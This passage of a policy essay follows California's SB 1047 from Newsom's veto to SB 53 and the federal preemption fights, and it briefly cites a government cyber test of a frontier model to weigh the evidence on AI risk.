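The evidence on cyberattacks has since become much stronger. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests on a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts.

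The test conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. Breaking into a simulated network also caused no real harm, let alone the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that the bill was meant to prevent. Even so, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

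The missing safeguards matter most for the argument about open weights. OpenAI can keep safeguards on in a model it hosts, but users could remove them from an equally capable model whose weights were published, and the test would then resemble real conditions more closely. In 2024 opponents could fairly call AI-driven attacks on this scale hypothetical. By the end of 2026 the ability to carry them out could be demonstrated, although mass harm from them could not.

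### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) agreed with the letters that he should reject the bill, but he rejected some of their main arguments and left out others.

| Subject | The letters Barkley signed | Newsom's message |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The bill would stifle it | The bill might curtail it |
| Evidence | Regulation should be "grounded in evidence" | Regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" |
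| Size threshold | Confusing, and unfair to companies that invest heavily | Takes no account of how a model is used; smaller models may be as dangerous |
| Acting before harm occurs | The June letter objects to the precautionary principle | California cannot wait for a major catastrophe |
| California acting alone | The June letter warns that the state would be an outlier | "May well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act |
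| Open-weight models | A main objection in both letters | Not mentioned |
| Startups | The bill would discourage them | Not mentioned |
| Developers' liability | The June letter objects to it | Not mentioned, though "bad actors" should face severe consequences |

The agreement on evidence is limited. Newsom wanted better evidence about which safeguards to require, but he accepted that the state should require some, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted". Publishing and following such a protocol was one of the bill's central requirements.

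Newsom and the June signatories both thought training cost was a poor guide to risk, but the signatories worried about burdens on companies above the threshold, while Newsom worried about dangerous models below it. The obvious remedy for his concern is to regulate more developers, including some of the small ones the veto letter was meant to protect. He was right that the bill could not easily adapt here, because the state agency could not change the dollar threshold to cover a specialised model that cost $20 million to train.

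Barkley's argument was weaker when he wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Mowshowitz points out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill restricted the release of dangerous models, not particular functions. A shop using a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no new duties. Mowshowitz also argues that rules for particular uses cannot prevent catastrophes, because people can turn a general-purpose model to any use once they have it, and the developer of an open model cannot stop them.

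The silence on open models is surprising, because Newsom had raised the subject less than two weeks earlier. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, he spoke on 17 September of a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying at a Salesforce conference that day that California dominated the field and he did not want to lose that.

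There is no evidence that the letters changed Newsom's decision. He did not refer to either of them in his message, and although the organisers last updated the veto letter's list of signatories the day before the veto, Li and others had been making the same complaint for months. The letters were also a small part of the opposition. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign over the bill.

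### Reactions to the veto

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said the governor's office should have raised its concerns while there was still time to amend the bill, and that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. He also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill was not based on empirical evidence, since leading AI experts had helped to write it. That last reply is weak, because expert involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously but does not measure the risk or show whether the safeguards would work.

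Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom's stated reasons were the real ones. He argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered smaller models, and he suspected that concern for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambition had led to the veto. His point about a broader bill is persuasive, but he offers no direct evidence of Newsom's motives.

Daniel Castro, who had signed both letters with Barkley, welcomed the veto in ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), saying that California had avoided a "potentially devastating blow" to its technology sector and that the bill's safety measures had no basis in evidence. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dismisses those measures as "security theater". No statement on the veto from Barkley or the Abundance Institute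 has been found.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with researchers, including Li, on new safeguards, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports. He also told state agencies to expand their assessments of potentially catastrophic risks from AI.

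## Whether one state should set AI rules for the whole country

The June 2024 letter briefly addresses federalism near its end. In the copy hosted by the International Center for Law & Economics, the signatories call SB 1047 "broadly inconsistent" with the direction suggested by the US Senate's Bipartisan Working Group on AI, and say California would probably become an "unfortunate outlier". But the working group had only made suggestions, and Congress had not passed a law that California's bill could depart from. The bill's final text also allowed for a future federal law. The act would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and it would have required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies.

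The June signatories asked nothing of Congress. A year later, Barkley asked it to stop states from making AI-specific rules at all.

### The July 2025 article

In *AI Regulation’s State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, published in *The Washington Times* on 2 July, Longe and Barkley (2025) defend a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which its backers had put into a federal budget bill. The Senate had already rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*).

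SB 1047 is the article's main example of a state overstepping. Longe and Barkley write that the bill would have regulated systems "developed within state borders". They argue that because most major AI companies are headquartered in California, the bill would in effect have set national policy, with "one state dictating terms to 49 others".

Longe and Barkley also object to the number of state proposals. Lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and the two expected conflicting rules that no company could reasonably follow. They compare this to data privacy, where they say, without citing a study, that companies spend billions of dollars on differing and sometimes contradictory state requirements. They think AI rules would cost more because the rules would affect every business that uses AI.

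Under the moratorium, states could still have prosecuted fraud, discrimination and privacy violations, and passed new laws that applied regardless of the technology. Longe and Barkley cite the Clinton administration's light-touch policy on internet commerce as a model.

The complaint that California would set AI rules for the whole country is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If California's law becomes the national standard, companies have one set of rules to follow. A patchwork arises only if other states pass different laws, and then California is not setting their rules. Both complaints could be partly true if California set a minimum that other states added to, but Longe and Barkley do not develop this argument.

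They also treat the size of the opposition (260 state legislators, 40 attorneys general and more than 100 organisations) as proof that states were protecting their own authority. But officials who disliked the moratorium on its merits would have organised too.

### Who the bill would have reached

The phrase "developed within state borders" is wrong, because the bill's final text does not limit coverage by where a developer is based or trains its models. It defines a "developer" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group that carries out the initial training of a covered model. Wiener said the bill covered developers that do business in California, as the state's privacy law does. The definitions do not contain that limit either, so courts would probably have had to draw it from the general rules on when a state may regulate outsiders.

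The error weakens the article's case. In Longe and Barkley's account, California would have had national influence because the companies were based there, and would have lost it if they moved. Under the bill as written, a Texas company that sold access to Californians would have had to adopt a safety protocol before it began training in Texas, even if most of its users lived in other states. Those users could not vote for California's legislature, which is a serious objection to the bill wherever the companies are based.

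SB 1047 would have bound AI developers, but other states could still have written their own laws. People outside California might have gotten new models later or not at all. They would also have shared in any protection the bill provided, since epidemics and cyberattacks can spread across state lines. These effects on other states are a good reason for a national rule, but they do not show that the country is better off with no rule in the meantime.

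### Would companies have left?

The bill's reach weakens the June letter's warning that compliance costs could drive businesses out of California. The signatories added that California had a deficit and relied on capital gains taxes, so even a marginal shift of AI startups to other states could hurt its finances. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI made a similar prediction in August 2024 and argued that Congress should regulate AI to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

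A covered developer would have had to give up its business in California, which Wiener called the fifth largest economy in the world, to escape the law. Most startups had no reason to move because they did not train covered models.

Some companies might have left California anyway, and the state would have lost their tax revenue. Y Combinator had claimed that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burden, and some founders might have left because they believed this mistaken claim. Others might have left because they took the bill as a sign of stricter laws to come.

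Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong. He added that San Francisco had recovered after commentators declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. This is good evidence against a mass exodus. But the budget argument depended only on a marginal shift, and Wiener's examples do little to rule that out, because a growing industry can lose some companies and still grow.

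### Acting while Congress does not

Wiener's main defence of state action was that nobody else was acting. In his August 2024 letter to Lofgren, he wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law in decades, apart from the TikTok ban. It had not legislated on data privacy or net neutrality, and California had stepped in on both. In his press release after the veto, he blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis". Newsom had also accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted.

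Wiener thought California had given its residents privacy protection that Congress had failed to provide, while Longe and Barkley thought the states' privacy laws had created an expensive muddle. Congress could have ended the muddle by passing a national privacy law. The example supports federal legislation, but it is much weaker support for stopping the states when no federal law is ready to replace theirs.

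State legislators made this objection to the moratorium. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, point out that it would have lasted ten years even if Congress never set a standard of its own. They write that it would have blocked election deepfake laws in 20 states and Colorado's law on AI in important decisions about consumers and employees. Katie Fry Hester is a Maryland state senator, Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology, and legislators from six other states co-signed the open letter the article is based on.

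Longe and Barkley answer that general laws would remain. That works well for ordinary wrongs such as discrimination by a lender, which can break the same law with or without AI, but poorly for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Fraud and discrimination laws do not require anyone to test, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make biological weapons, so a state that wants such tests has to pass a law about AI models. Negligence suits would still have been possible, but only after people had been hurt.

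Longe and Barkley's article praises the European Union for not letting its members create contradictory rules, but the EU did this by passing binding rules of its own. Its AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of SB 1047's. A similar US law would give companies the uniformity Longe and Barkley want, but it would also regulate more models than SB 1047 would have.

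### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out some of the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The group's three leaders welcomed the law in the governor's announcement (Governor of California, 2025), although Li had opposed SB 1047.

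The table compares the two, using *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a September hearing.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
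| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish a redacted protocol | Write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No such ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; an earlier draft had audits from 2030 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
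| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $500 million in computing, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

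SB 53 also has no general duty of reasonable care. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use does not have to reduce it. That is slightly too strong, because a large developer must describe its approach to reducing such risks in a framework and then follow it, though the developer decides how much to promise.

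Some of SB 53's changes addressed objections in the June letter. The bill has no dollar test for training costs, so a competitor cannot avoid coverage by waiting for computing to get cheaper. Its revenue test spares smaller companies most of the compliance work. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations then objected to the revenue test, arguing that small developers can also build dangerous models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

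Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below SB 53's computing threshold, but tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, suggested that outsiders could hijack them far more easily than comparable American models. So the federal government could find weaknesses in models that the state law did not cover.

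### Do frontier laws form a patchwork?

SB 1047 would have been the only state law of its kind in 2024, so it could not have created a patchwork by itself. The count of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of what frontier developers faced a year later, because most bills never pass and many that pass deal with deepfakes, advisory councils or grants. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer named only three significant state bills on frontier models, in California, New York and Michigan. All three required large developers to publish safety protocols.

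By 2026 three states had AI safety laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a press release from Wiener's office, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law that was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

The laws differ, but a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, New York's legislature passed a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A developer that reports within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are in danger, meets both that deadline and California's. An audit done for Illinois doesn't break any California rule. These differences add cost and paperwork, but the laws would conflict only if one state required what another forbade, and Longe and Barkley give no example of that among frontier AI laws.

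Release bans could have caused more trouble, because a company might have had to withhold in one state a model that was legal in another. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model in New York if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, while California's SB 53 has no such ban.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. In *Three Issues with the Trump Administration’s Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, Nabil (2025) of the National Taxpayers Union finds that state rules on employment, housing, health care and consumer protection are increasingly hard for national developers to navigate. Nabil still rejects a blanket ban on state laws because it would go well beyond the problem. Anthropic took a similar position on SB 53. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork but supported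 the bill because, it told the legislature, AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

To avoid duplication, SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models separately and lets the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those the law requires.

### Preemption after the moratorium

The campaign for preemption continued after the Senate vote. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Some House Republicans, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, objected to it as federal overreach (Reason, 2025).

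President Trump issued an executive order the following month. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, he told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflicted with national AI policy and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also told federal agencies to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.

According to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had supported SB 1047, so the lawsuit does not necessarily reflect opposition to all state regulation of AI. The case concerned a law on discrimination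 by AI systems and left open whether a law on frontier AI, such as SB 53, would survive a similar challenge.

On 28 January 2026, a coalition urged Congress to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws, in a letter that R Street published as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Neil Chilson signed for the Abundance Institute, Barkley's employer, according to the copy from Americans for Prosperity (2026). The White House made its own request for preemption on 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026). No statement from Barkley himself on SB 53, or on preemption in 2026, has come to light, but his employer's position had become narrower than the ten-year moratorium he defended in 2025.

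In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a three-year bar on state laws about AI development. SB 1047 would have fallen into that category, and so does much of SB 53. But most of the patchwork consists of rules on hiring and health care, which mainly concern how people use AI. A bar limited to development would therefore have the least effect on the rules that best support the patchwork argument.

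The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC had opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic victory in the November midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. Such a standard could give companies the single set of rules Longe and Barkley asked for while still imposing the kind of duties Barkley opposed in 2024.

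### SB 53 as a test of the 2024 predictions

SB 53 tests some predictions about SB 1047 better than others. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a 2025 press release from Wiener's office, states that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. If developers stay in California and keep publishing open-weight models under SB 53, the June signatories can fairly reply that it lacks the provisions they feared most. If developers leave because of SB 53, that would be stronger evidence for the predictions, because SB 1047 would have given them more reason to go.

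SB 53 is a better test of what it costs to write and publish a safety plan, since both it and SB 1047 required one. But several leading companies already published such plans voluntarily, and SB 53 requires them only from companies with high revenue. A smaller company training a covered model would have had to do more under SB 1047.

Chilson's prediction of a safety "monoculture" is harder to test. Developers can read and copy the frameworks that others publish under SB 53, but no court will use those frameworks to decide whether a developer took reasonable care under that law. If the frameworks became more alike, imitation or shared technical standards could explain it, and the effect of liability would still be unknown.

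The claim that California sets policy for other states does not depend on liability, and SB 53 gives it some support. Wiener's office says New York built on California's law. But New York's legislators chose to do so, and Illinois went further by requiring audits.
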